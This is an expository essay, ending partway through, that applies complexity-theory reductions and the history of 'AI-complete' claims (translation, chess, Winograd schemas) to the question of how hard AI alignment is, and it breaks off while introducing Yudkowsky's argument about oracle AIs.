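# Reduction and AI-completeness arguments about how hard AI alignment is

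## What it means for one research problem to be at least as hard as another

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Researchers disagree a great deal about how hard this is, and some try to settle the matter by comparing it to a problem that people already regard as very hard, such as working out what is morally right or getting a machine to report everything it knows. They argue that anyone who aligned a powerful AI could solve that other problem with little further work. If they are right, alignment is at least as hard as the other problem.

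The pattern comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Complexity theorists can rarely prove outright that a problem is hard, but they can often prove that one problem is at least as hard as another. They do this with a reduction, which is a way of turning any solution of the first problem into a solution of the second with little extra computation. A reduction in complexity theory is an exact mathematical object, but in arguments about alignment it is mostly an analogy. Working through a real reduction makes it easier to see where the analogy can go wrong.

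### A worked example: independent set and clique

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses Facebook to explain one of the standard hard problems, which is to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. Theorists call such a group a clique. There are far too many groups of 300 to check them all, and Fortnow adds that nobody knows a much faster method.

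The opposite task is to find an independent set, which here means 300 users of whom no two are friends. A program that finds cliques can do this too. We make a new list containing exactly the pairs of users who are *not* friends (the complement graph) and run the clique program on it. If the program finds a group of 300, every two people in it are paired on the new list, so no two are friends and the group is an independent set. If it finds no such group, there is no independent set of that size, because it would have shown up as a clique on the new list.

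Five people are enough to check this by hand. Ann, Bo, Cy, Di and Ed sit in a row, and each is friends only with the people in the adjacent seats. The four friendships are Ann–Bo, Bo–Cy, Cy–Di and Di–Ed. Five people form ten pairs, so the new list has the other six: Ann–Cy, Ann–Di, Ann–Ed, Bo–Di, Bo–Ed and Cy–Ed. The only three people who are all paired with each other on this list are Ann, Cy and Ed, and no two of them are friends.

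The extra work in this reduction is the translation, which means making the new list by checking each pair once. For a thousand people that takes 499,500 checks, which is trivial compared with the search itself.

### Which way the difficulty runs

In this example, independent set is the source problem and clique is the target problem. The reduction shows that clique is at least as hard as independent set. Making the new list takes almost no work, so an easy way to solve clique would also give us an easy way to solve independent set. Therefore, if independent set is hard, clique can't be easy.

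People often get the direction of a reduction backwards, partly because of the vocabulary. Theorists say "independent set reduces to clique", which sounds as if clique were the smaller problem. The direction is easier to see with sorting. Anyone who can sort a list of numbers can find the smallest one by sorting the list and reading off the first entry. So finding the smallest number reduces to sorting, and sorting is at least as hard as finding the smallest number. It doesn't follow that finding the smallest number is hard, since it takes only one pass through the list.

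The same mistake is possible in arguments about alignment. To show that alignment is at least as hard as ethics, a pessimist must show that an aligned AI would give us a complete theory of ethics. The converse, that a complete theory of ethics would let us align AI, may or may not be true. If true, it would show only that ethics is at least as hard as alignment.

(Independent set and clique happen to reduce to each other, because making the new list twice brings back the old one. They are therefore equally hard. Most reductions come with no such return journey.)

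### Hard and complete problems

Theorists also use reductions to compare one problem with a whole class of problems. The best-known class is NP, the problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. Clique is in NP because a computer can quickly check that 300 given people are all friends, even if it can't find them quickly. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

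The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition names up to three variables, specifies a value for each, and requires at least one of them to have its specified value. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of yes and no meets every condition. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT. According to Fortnow, tens of thousands of problems are now reducible to each other in this way, so either all of them have a fast method or none do.

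Some families of equivalent problems have no theorem showing that a large, natural class of problems reduces to them, the way all of NP reduces to 3-SAT. Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes 3SUM, which asks whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps, and for a long time nearly everyone believed that nothing substantially faster existed. Some 15 to 20 other problems have substantially faster methods if and only if 3SUM does. No such theorem is known for 3SUM, which Gasarch regretted in notes from about 2024, because one would have given a reason to believe the problem is hard beyond the fact that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method.

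AI researchers borrowed the word "complete" to call some tasks "AI-complete", meaning that they seemed to need machine intelligence as general as a human's. There is no equivalent of the Cook–Levin theorem for intelligence, so at best the term describes a family of problems like 3SUM's, which might all turn out to be hard or all turn out not to be.

### What happened when a source problem turned out to be easier

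Every statement so far is conditional. For example, clique is hard if independent set is hard. A reduction shows that the target problem is at least as hard as the source problem actually is, so if the source turns out to be easier than people thought, the reduction shows less about the target's difficulty. This happened on a large scale in October 2026.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on its worst inputs with n variables. This minimum doubles each time a certain fixed number of variables is added. ETH is a stronger assumption than the claim that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithms, and it gives more precise results. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists some of them. If ETH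 is true, the clique problem on n people also takes exponential time in n in the worst case, and no algorithm can find a clique of k people much faster than trying every group of k, which takes roughly n^k steps.

On October 26, OpenAI released a proof that ETH is false. Its algorithm solves 3-SAT in a number of steps whose exponent grows like n · log log n / √(log n). This is only slightly less than n, but as n grows it falls below any fixed fraction of n, which ETH rules out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation, which Anthropic's AI model found independently.

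The reductions still prove that a sufficiently fast algorithm for the target problem would yield a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. Before October, that consequence counted as absurd, and this was the only argument against a fast algorithm for the target. The consequence is no longer absurd, so the lower bounds have lost their support, though Fortnow points out that this doesn't make them false.

What became of each bound depended on the problem:

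- For clique on n people, the old bound is now false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) observes that the new speed-up carries over to independent set, because independent set has an efficient reduction to 3-SAT. The complement trick then carries it from independent set to clique, since the new list has just as many people on it as the old one.
- For cliques of a given size k, the n^k bound may still be true. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports a proposal by Stefan Szeider to assume outright that a grid-shaped version of clique is hard, and the old bound follows from that assumption.
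- For the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a list of cities), nothing changed. Its reduction to 3-SAT produces too many variables for the new algorithm to be of any help.

The travelling salesman case shows that translating a problem can cancel any benefit a reduction might have had. *Monotone Local Search* gives a numerical example. Some graph problems require the chosen points to be connected, and the natural way of expressing this in 3-SAT turns n points into about n · log n variables. With that many variables, the new algorithm's running time has an exponent of around n · √(log n) · log log n. This is larger than n, so going through 3-SAT is slower than trying every subset.

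Reductions can lose hardness in the same way. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) tabulates how much larger the target gets in a range of known reductions. For example, redrawing a 3-SAT formula of size s so that no connections cross can produce a formula of size up to s². Suppose solving the original takes 2^s steps. Solving the redrawn formula then also takes at least about 2^s steps, but in terms of its own length L = s², this is only 2^√L. For a problem about placing guards on a hilly terrain, the size grows to s³, so the bound is only 2^∛L.

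The paper's main point is that theorists can keep the old reductions and start from a weaker assumption. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that no satisfiability algorithm can reduce the exponent to a fixed power of the input length below the first, such as L^0.99. The October algorithms don't do that, so they leave the conjecture unrefuted. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the lower bounds can be recovered from this conjecture with a very small loss in the exponent. Some finer distinctions are lost, but Molter recovers several of them from another assumption. All of these results depend on the reductions themselves being correct.

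In 2016, Fortnow granted in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* that nobody could be completely confident in the assumption that a source problem is hard, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions soon. That view was reasonable, and it held up for ten years. Then, as Gasarch writes, "three of my favorite hardness assumptions had a bad month". ETH was disproved, Anthropic brought 3SUM down to about n^1.9992 steps, and a similar assumption about shortest paths in networks was also disproved. A fourth assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. The evidence for all four had largely been that many able people had worked on the problem without success.

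### The cost of running an algorithm and the effort of finding one

Complexity theory measures the steps a computer takes when it runs an algorithm. When people argue about how hard alignment is, they usually mean the amount of work it will take to discover a solution. These two quantities can differ greatly, and refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a clear example.

ETH had stood for 27 years. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million tokens of output (roughly ten million words) and no human input. That is very little work for a discovery on a major open problem.

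Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated the input size at which OpenAI's algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the better of its two versions, that size is 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits, so the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in any computer's memory. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a reason to think that tuning won't fix this, since within the model its calculations use, no algorithm of the same general type gains anything on 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version will ever beat the method behind today's practical 3-SAT programs.

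Exhaustive search is the mirror image. It takes no effort at all to discover and an absurd amount of time to run.

A theorem that some problem takes a long time to compute doesn't establish how long researchers will need to find a method that works. It may not even be much of a guide to running time in practice, because such a bound holds for the worst inputs, and the inputs people care about may be much easier. Fortnow remarks that NP-complete problems could lack any fast general algorithm while existing programs "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". The same caution applies to citing Rice's theorem, a result about what no program can decide about all other programs, as a reason why alignment must be hard.

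Whether one problem is at least as hard as another depends on what counts as solving each. A method might have to work in every possible case, in typical cases, or only well enough to avoid a catastrophe. A problem that is impossible to solve in every possible case can be routine to solve in typical cases.

### The same reasoning for research problems

Reductions do have a version for research effort, and it is simple enough to state in one line. Let effort(A) stand for the least amount of work that would solve problem A, and suppose that any solution of A yields a solution of B for extra work t. Then one way to solve B is to solve A by the cheapest route and do the extra work. The cheapest way to solve B can't cost more than that:

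effort(B) ≤ effort(A) + t

Moving t to the other side gives the form that the arguments about alignment need:

effort(A) ≥ effort(B) − t

Here B is the source problem, A is the target and t is the effort of translating between them. If, to use invented numbers, B takes at least 100 researcher-years and t is 10, then A takes at least 90. If A could be solved in 60, B could be solved in 70, which contradicts the assumption that B takes at least 100.

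The estimate of t needs as much scrutiny as the estimate of B. If the translation took 95 researcher-years, the lower bound on A would be only 5, and we would learn almost nothing from the comparison. An argument that ends with "and from there it is a short step to B" depends entirely on that step being short.

Suppose someone invents a new method that solves B in 5 researcher-years. The inequality then gives effort(A) ≥ 5 − 10 = −5, which is true of any problem and so puts no useful bound on A. This doesn't show that A has become easier. The new method might help with A too, or A might still take 300 researcher-years for reasons unrelated to B. We have only lost one reason to think A is hard. The same would be true of ETH-based lower bounds if ETH were refuted, and it applies to any alignment argument whose source problem has since been solved by a large language model.

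The inequality also holds only if both efforts assume the same methods and the same solver, a condition people rarely state. Suppose the figure of 100 for B comes from watching philosophers or linguists work unaided, while the people attempting A will have AI systems to do most of the labour. Subtracting t from 100 then shows that A would take the unaided scholars at least 90, but it doesn't give a minimum for the people who will attempt A with AI.

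The standard of success has to match too. Suppose nobody has found a complete and final theory of B in two thousand years of trying, and a solution of A would produce good answers to B in ordinary cases. Solving A then solves a weaker problem, ordinary-case B, and the bound has to use the effort for that problem, which may be far below 100. Both problems go by the same name, so an argument can switch from one standard to the other without any change in wording.

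3-SAT also has infinitely many inputs, so theorists can study how the work grows with input size, whereas "solve ethics" has only one. People will solve it once or never, and nobody will learn effort(B) until the work is over. Until then, people have to estimate it from the record of failed attempts. Gasarch called that record for 3SUM worth noting but "not mathematical evidence", and it was much cleaner than the record for any philosophical problem.

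But the inequality implies a prediction. If any solution of A yields B for a small t, then B should follow soon after A has really been solved. If it doesn't, either t was large or the reduction never held.

### Any solution, or only the route we know

The inequality rests on the words "*any* solution of A". Many arguments establish something that sounds similar and isn't. Two claims get confused:

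1. Any solution of A would give us B.
2. The route to A that we know passes through B.

The first is a true reduction, while the second is a method-bound claim, which doesn't rule out other ways to reach A. The second also supports a different inequality. If one way to reach A is to solve B and then do some further work r, then effort(A) ≤ effort(B) + r, which is an upper bound on the effort A requires. If B takes 100 researcher-years and r takes 20, the second claim implies that A takes at most 120, but A could still take only 3. Mistaking a method-bound claim for a reduction is therefore the same error as concluding that finding the smallest number in a list is hard because sorting the list would accomplish it.

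Complexity theory has its own examples, in which the mistake is easy to identify. In 2025 a journal published Ke Xu and Guangyan Zhou's "SAT requires exhaustive search", which offered a proof that satisfiability problems can't be solved much faster than by trying every possibility. Allender and Williams (2026), in *Comment on "SAT requires exhaustive search"*, replied that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for the problem. A proof of a lower bound has to rule out every algorithm that would beat the bound, including those nobody has thought of. If it covers only algorithms of a certain form, some other algorithm could still be faster.

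The other example is more respectable, since everybody involved called it a hypothesis. Vyas and Williams (2020), in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, describe how it came about. It concerns satisfiability problems whose conditions can each mention up to k variables instead of three. All three known families of methods saved a little over exhaustive search, and the saving shrank in proportion to 1/k as k grew. Researchers then hypothesized that no algorithm could do better. OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 does better for every fixed k, so the hypothesis is false, and the limit the three families shared was a limit of those methods rather than of the problem.

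A fairly good test for telling the two claims apart is whether someone with a working solution of A, but no knowledge of how it was built, could use it to solve B with little extra work. With clique they could, by feeding in the new list and reading off the independent set, whatever goes on inside the program. An argument that depends on a solution of B being a component of the solution of A is method-bound.

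Method-bound claims still have value. If every proposed route to A goes through B, and B looks hopeless, then someone who has to deliver A within five years is in trouble and ought to know it. The claim fairly describes the current state of the art, but unlike a true reduction, it stops holding once someone finds a single new method for A that doesn't require solving B.

### Which version of alignment

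So far A has stood for "alignment", but alignment has more than one version, and these arguments depend heavily on which one A stands for.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a fairly weak definition of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He counts an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it fails, and calls this intent alignment. For example, an AI that sets out to buy apples because it wrongly believes its operator wants them has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano wanted a separate term for this problem to distinguish it from others such as "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy". Anyone who wants to show that alignment is at least as hard as philosophy therefore can't simply use his definition, because it was meant to exclude solving philosophy.

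Stronger versions of alignment require the AI to succeed as well as try, or replace what the operator wants with what would really be good by the operator's own standards, or by everyone's. The strongest version is what earlier writers called Friendly AI, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that could safely run on its own because it has fully and correctly adopted human values.

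The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines the problem by outcome instead. Carlsmith asks that people avoid losing control to AI systems and gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. On this definition, people solve the problem if they build superintelligent agents and can safely draw on their main abilities. They "handle" it if they use such agents in more restricted ways, and "avoid" it if they never build them. In an earlier posting of the essay, Carlsmith concedes that the definition is "somewhat deviant" because it doesn't assume that the AI systems are aligned in the usual strong sense. The problem could count as solved even if an AI never shared our values.

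Both numbers in the inequality depend on which version of alignment is meant. Suppose again that B takes 100 researcher-years, and let B be the problem of producing a full account of human values. A perfected Friendly AI would contain such an account or could produce one on request, so t might be 2, and Friendly AI would take at least 98 researcher-years. An AI that merely tries to help its operator might be no good at philosophy. Getting from that AI to B could take another 90 researcher-years, which would show only that intent alignment takes at least 10. The reduction is therefore convincing for Friendly AI, which few people expect to need in full before powerful AI arrives, but weak for intent alignment, which many researchers are working on. Proving the reduction for Friendly AI and then drawing a conclusion about alignment in general changes the target problem between the premise and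 the conclusion.

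## Tasks once thought to need full human intelligence

AI researchers applied this kind of argument to everyday human abilities, such as translating, seeing and following a conversation, long before anyone applied it to alignment. They called these tasks AI-complete. The source problem in these arguments is building a machine with general human-level intelligence, and the target is a single task. Machines now do several of these tasks well, so we can compare the claims with what happened, which nobody can yet do for alignment.

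### Where the term came from

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s. Erik Mueller used the term early on in his 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming, a subject he and Dyer had already written about in *Towards a Computational Theory of Human Daydreaming* (1985). Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem, and explained that if we could solve any one problem in AI, we could solve all the rest.

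The term *AI-complete* entered the Jargon File, a well-known dictionary of programmers' slang, in 1991. The entry describes such a problem as "just too hard" and gives vision and natural language as examples. Its evidence is that all attempts to solve these problems had so far failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require. The 1991 version dates the words "so far" with the year in brackets, and the 1993 version changes only the year.

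In a 1992 encyclopedia entry, which Yampolskiy quotes in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Stuart Shapiro listed four AI-complete areas: language, vision, problem solving, and knowledge representation together with reasoning. Shapiro argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. The conclusion doesn't clearly follow, since there is more to intelligence than knowing a lot. For vision, Shapiro argued that interpreting an image correctly implies general intelligence, provided we take "interpreting" broadly enough. That is certainly true, but under such a broad definition a program could find tumours in X-rays better than any doctor and still not have solved vision.

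### A person in place of the formal definition

Cook and Levin could prove 3-SAT complete because NP has an exact definition, which the class of "problems that need intelligence" lacks. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to define that class exactly, in terms of what people can do.

Yampolskiy imagines a function called the human oracle. It takes in a string of text and returns an answer, and it can do anything that at least one human mind can do. An AI problem is any problem the oracle can solve. A problem is then AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

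1. The human oracle can solve it.
2. A polynomial-time algorithm can convert every other AI problem into it. (Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.)

The first problem Yampolskiy puts in this class is the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine in writing and tries to tell whether it is a person. People can pass it, so it meets the first condition. It meets the second because the judge can ask the machine any problem the oracle can solve and expect the oracle's answer, and converting the problem into such a question takes almost no computation.

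Yampolskiy then adds other problems to the class by reducing known members to them. A machine that answers questions as well as a person could pass the Turing test, as long as it can handle questions that refer back to earlier ones. A machine that understands speech could answer written questions, because text-to-speech software can convert them first. This conversion is a valid reduction and takes as little computation as making the new list of pairs in the clique example. He classifies computer programming as AI-hard but not AI-complete, since some programming assignments are beyond any human.

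Chess is not in the class of AI-complete problems, because a chess position can't hold enough information to encode an arbitrary question. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or occupied by one of twelve kinds of piece, which gives at most 13^64 arrangements. That is about 237 bits, or roughly thirty characters of text, which is shorter than most questions a judge might ask.

The weak point is the Turing test itself. If a judge asks for the proof of a difficult theorem, a machine can say it has no idea, as most people would, and still pass as human. So a machine that passes the ordinary test can't necessarily solve every problem that some human can solve. We can fix this by requiring the machine to answer as well as the best human mind would on every subject, but then the test is complete because we defined it to include every other problem. An earlier formalisation, by Luis von Ahn and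 colleagues in 2003, has a similar weakness. It counts a problem as hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that a solution is hard to find, which Yampolskiy describes as a definition by "democratic consensus".

Most AI tasks also lack the formal statement that a proof of hardness needs, one that specifies exactly what the inputs are and which output is right for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of deciding whether White has a winning strategy from a given position on an n × n chessboard. The answer is yes or no, and we can ask how the work grows with n. Translating a letter well has no single right output, since two good translators will produce different letters. Letting a human oracle decide gives us a rule of sorts, but no theorem describes what people can and can't work out, so a proof has little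 to start from.

"AI-complete" therefore remained a conjecture, and the arguments for it were about particular tasks. Three of them made definite enough predictions to check.

### Translation and the toy box

In *AI-Complete*, Alex_Altair and Costanza R give the usual reason for including translation, which is that understanding arbitrary language seems to require broad general knowledge. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made that argument decades earlier and in much more detail. According to Hirst (2013), Bar-Hillel began working on machine translation in 1951 and was the first person to work on it full-time. In 1960 he told his colleagues to give up on fully automatic, high-quality translation.

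Bar-Hillel (1960) bases the argument of *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* on a very short story. Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages have different words for the two. Every competent reader of English chooses the playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could enable a computer to choose the right meaning.

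The standard answer at the time came from Warren Weaver, who had suggested in 1949 that a program could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they also use knowledge that isn't in the text. A program that relies on neighbouring words might treat "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means the writing tool. It would then get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but misread "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means a playpen. Readers know how big things are, so they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.

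Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine this knowledge. He replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Even an encyclopedia wouldn't be enough, because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work out such facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and in 1960 nobody had made a serious proposal for getting a machine to do the same in the right circumstances.

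Bar-Hillel claimed that translating as well as a qualified human takes general knowledge and the ability to reason with it. He separately claimed that machines would not have these in the foreseeable future. His standard of success was also high. He admitted that sentences like the one about the toy box might be rare and that a whole scientific article might contain none, but as long as they turned up sometimes, a human would have to check the output. He also warned against the "80% fallacy", the belief that once a program has removed most of the ambiguity from a text, the rest will take only a little more work. He expected the rest to take many times the effort, with a few percent out of reach.

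This argument was an appendix to Bar-Hillel's (1960) survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, which also has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics". But statistical methods later succeeded. From the 1990s, researchers built programs that used large collections of translated documents to estimate which phrases correspond. Neural networks replaced these programs in the 2010s, and Google began moving its translation service to one in 2016. The networks learned from pairs of sentences in two languages. They translated much ordinary text well enough to be useful but could not do any other task.

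Large language models learn to translate differently. Developers train them to predict text of every kind, and they gain the ability to translate along with many others. In the annual evaluation run by the Conference on Machine Translation, general-purpose models were among the strongest systems in 2024 and 2025. No single score captures their quality, because a sentence has many good translations and people have to judge them. In 2026 the leading models translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly and can explain that a toy box is too big for a writing pen. This is weak evidence of their ability, since linguists have discussed the sentence in print for over sixty years and that discussion is presumably in the models' training data. Their skill with text that nobody has discussed is much stronger evidence. They still make mistakes, more often in languages with little written material, and people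 still check the translation when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Chess

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program built only to play chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game by saying "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

The computer scientist Ernest Davis writes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Hofstadter's great theme was the ability to step outside a task and look at it from a higher level. A player who can do this notices what kind of game is developing and what kind of opponent they face. If the best human players depend on that ability, it is natural to think that a machine would need it to beat them.

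IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. It won mainly by searching around 200 million positions a second, using a formula to score the positions it reached. Davis, writing after Kasparov won the first match in 1996, already thought the prediction had failed, because Deep Blue could beat almost anyone while knowing "astonishingly little about chess". It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality", and couldn't answer questions such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one.

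Davis also thought that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won the first match by working out where the machine was weak and steering the games there, which is the kind of stepping outside that Hofstadter had in mind. This is a good observation about Kasparov, but as a defence of the prediction it held for only about a year. Davis allowed for that too, and fell back on the claim that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable than one who can't. That is surely true, but it doesn't address what chess requires.

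Hofstadter later responded that Deep Blue's victory had no scientific interest. In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess and asks whether that reveals anything about how people play it. It doesn't, because Deep Blue plays in a different way. His prediction failed for the same reason, since he had a theory of how people play chess well and a machine could do it by another method.

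In 2026 a chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, but even the strongest of these programs can still only play chess.

### Pronoun puzzles

After computers mastered chess with specialized methods, a test of intelligence needed to be harder to pass that way. In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed one based on a pair of sentences from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema.

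*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, describes how carefully the designers tried to rule out shortcuts. The two sentences in a schema differ in only a word or two, and the test uses one of them, chosen at random. A rule such as "pick the noun nearest the pronoun" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so its expected score is 50%. Grammar and basic word meanings mustn't give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were carcinogenic" fails this requirement because women can't be carcinogenic. The answer also mustn't follow from which words tend to occur together. This rules out a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same text.

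Without the shortcuts, the schemas seemed to require common sense. A reader gets the trophy sentence right by knowing that a thing won't fit into a container if it is too big or the container is too small. Other schemas involve gratitude, embarrassment at parties, or what someone can see from behind a pillar. The designers expected that a system able to use all this knowledge would also know much more and could learn the rest.

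For several years the Winograd Schema Challenge looked as hard as its designers had hoped, but then scores rose very fast. The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the others come from Kocijan and colleagues, who put human accuracy at around 95%.

| Date | Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 60 similar pronoun problems, in the only competition ever held | 58% |
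| 2018 | The standard set of 285 sentences | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | The first 273 of those sentences | 72.5% |
| June 2019 | A related set, in a different format | 89.0% |
| November 2019 | The first 273 sentences again | 90.1% |

Researchers succeeded by taking a language model that had already learned from a very large amount of text and training it further on thousands of pronoun puzzles, without giving it rules about containers or gratitude. As of 2026, the original sentences have been on the web for well over a decade, so a new model's high score on them would show very little.

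Several people had predicted this. In February 2011 Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. Two months later the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, given the right resources. A graduate student, Vid Kocijan, did most of the work on the system that reached 72.5%, and he was later the first author of a paper on the challenge's defeat.

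Kocijan and colleagues had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to use it too. They now say it is a mistake to assume that a machine must do a task the way people do. They had treated a claim about one method as a reduction, which would have to hold for any method. They also say that people who propose a stand-in for a bigger problem rarely give a solid argument connecting the two.

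They also contrast their test with checkers, chess and go, which they say nobody thought essential to building an intelligent machine. This is slightly inaccurate, since Hofstadter had believed something quite close to that about chess. Once a program can do a task without intelligence, people easily forget that the task ever seemed to need it.

### Did the machines avoid the requirement or meet it?

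When a machine does a task thought to be AI-complete, either the task never needed general intelligence and the reduction was false, or it did need it and machines acquired enough general ability because that was easier to produce than people had thought. In the second case the reduction still holds, since a reduction can be correct even if its source problem turns out to be easy.

Chess is a clear case of a false reduction. A single narrow solution is enough to refute a reduction, and Deep Blue is such a solution. Someone with a working copy of it could not turn it into a general intelligence with a little extra work and would have to start from scratch.

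The pronoun puzzles look similar. The 2019 systems chose between two nouns and could not have planned what to pack in a suitcase, so it was possible to reach 90% on the test without common sense that could be used for anything else. A defender can reply that the test was flawed. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved from simple word associations, for example because people repair roofs more often than they repair trees. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues corrected for flaws in the data and the scoring, existing models' scores dropped significantly. Perhaps a perfect set of schemas would require common sense, but that supports the link between passing and common sense only for a test that nobody has managed to write. Davis could produce about three schemas an hour, and some of those turned out to be faulty.

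Whether translation needs general intelligence is harder to judge, because it depends on the standard of success. Ordinary text doesn't require it, since the dedicated networks of the 2010s translated most of it acceptably and had no other abilities. But Bar-Hillel's claim was about matching a qualified translator on everything, which those networks didn't do. The systems that have come closest are general-purpose language models, which can also answer questions about playpens, summarise contracts and write software. This is roughly what we would expect if he was right that translation at that level needs general intelligence, but wrong about how hard it would be to give a machine general knowledge. Nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia, because the models learned much of its content from text. They also draw the conclusion about the chairs when asked, without having stored it.

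This evidence isn't conclusive. A phone contains both a torch and a calculator, and it doesn't use the calculator to produce light. A language model might likewise translate by one set of mechanisms and answer questions by another. Some further experiments would help to decide the matter:

- Train a network on translation alone, as large as a general model, and test both on newly written sentences like the one about the toy box. If the narrow network does just as well, translation doesn't need general ability even at Bar-Hillel's standard.
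- Change the facts in the story. Suppose a giant drops a hollow fountain pen as long as a barn, and John crawls inside it to look for his toys. Now "The box was in the pen" refers to the writing tool. A translator that reasons about sizes should switch words, while one that relies on how "box" and "pen" usually go together should not.
- Find the part of a model that represents the sizes of objects and disrupt it. If the model starts to mistranslate "pen" and also gives bad advice about packing a suitcase, it was using the same knowledge for both.

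The last two fit a point that Kocijan and colleagues make about common sense. The facts about what fits into what are the same for a trophy in a suitcase and a quart of milk in a bottle, and they don't change whether someone is reading a story, loading a van or programming a robot. A system that has this knowledge in the ordinary sense should be able to use it in all of these situations, so one that can use it only to resolve pronouns has learned something else.

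Kocijan and colleagues concluded that common sense was still one of the major unsolved problems in AI. Part of their case is now out of date. They complained that models often gave nonsensical answers, and proposed harder tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now routinely do both. Other parts of the case still hold. A correct answer doesn't show how the system reached it. Models are trained on so much text that it is hard to be sure a test question is new to them. A model can also do something very difficult and then fail at something a child would get right, which we don't expect of a person with full understanding.

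If, as sceptics argue, current models lack full understanding, and yet they translate as well as a good human translator, then translating that well doesn't take full understanding and translation was never AI-complete. Anyone defending the claim that it is AI-complete must argue either that the models understand more than sceptics think or that their translations aren't yet good enough. Bar-Hillel would probably have argued the second, which is still reasonable for some texts and languages.

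## Safe question-answering machines and the claim that they need a fully aligned AI

People kept suggesting to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), that a superintelligence would be safe if it only answered questions and never acted in the world. Researchers call such a machine an oracle. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky applied the idea of AI-completeness to alignment, replying that an oracle able to answer one particular question "must be FAI-complete", where FAI stands for Friendly AI.

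Alex_Altair's *Fai-Complete* defines a problem as FAI-complete if solving it is equivalent to creating Friendly AI. The entry also attributes to the Institute the broader claim that any safe design for a superintelligence is FAI-complete. If that is right, nobody can put off the full problem by first building a limited but safe superintelligence, because the limited machine would take as much work as creating Friendly AI.

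### From one question to a Friendly AI

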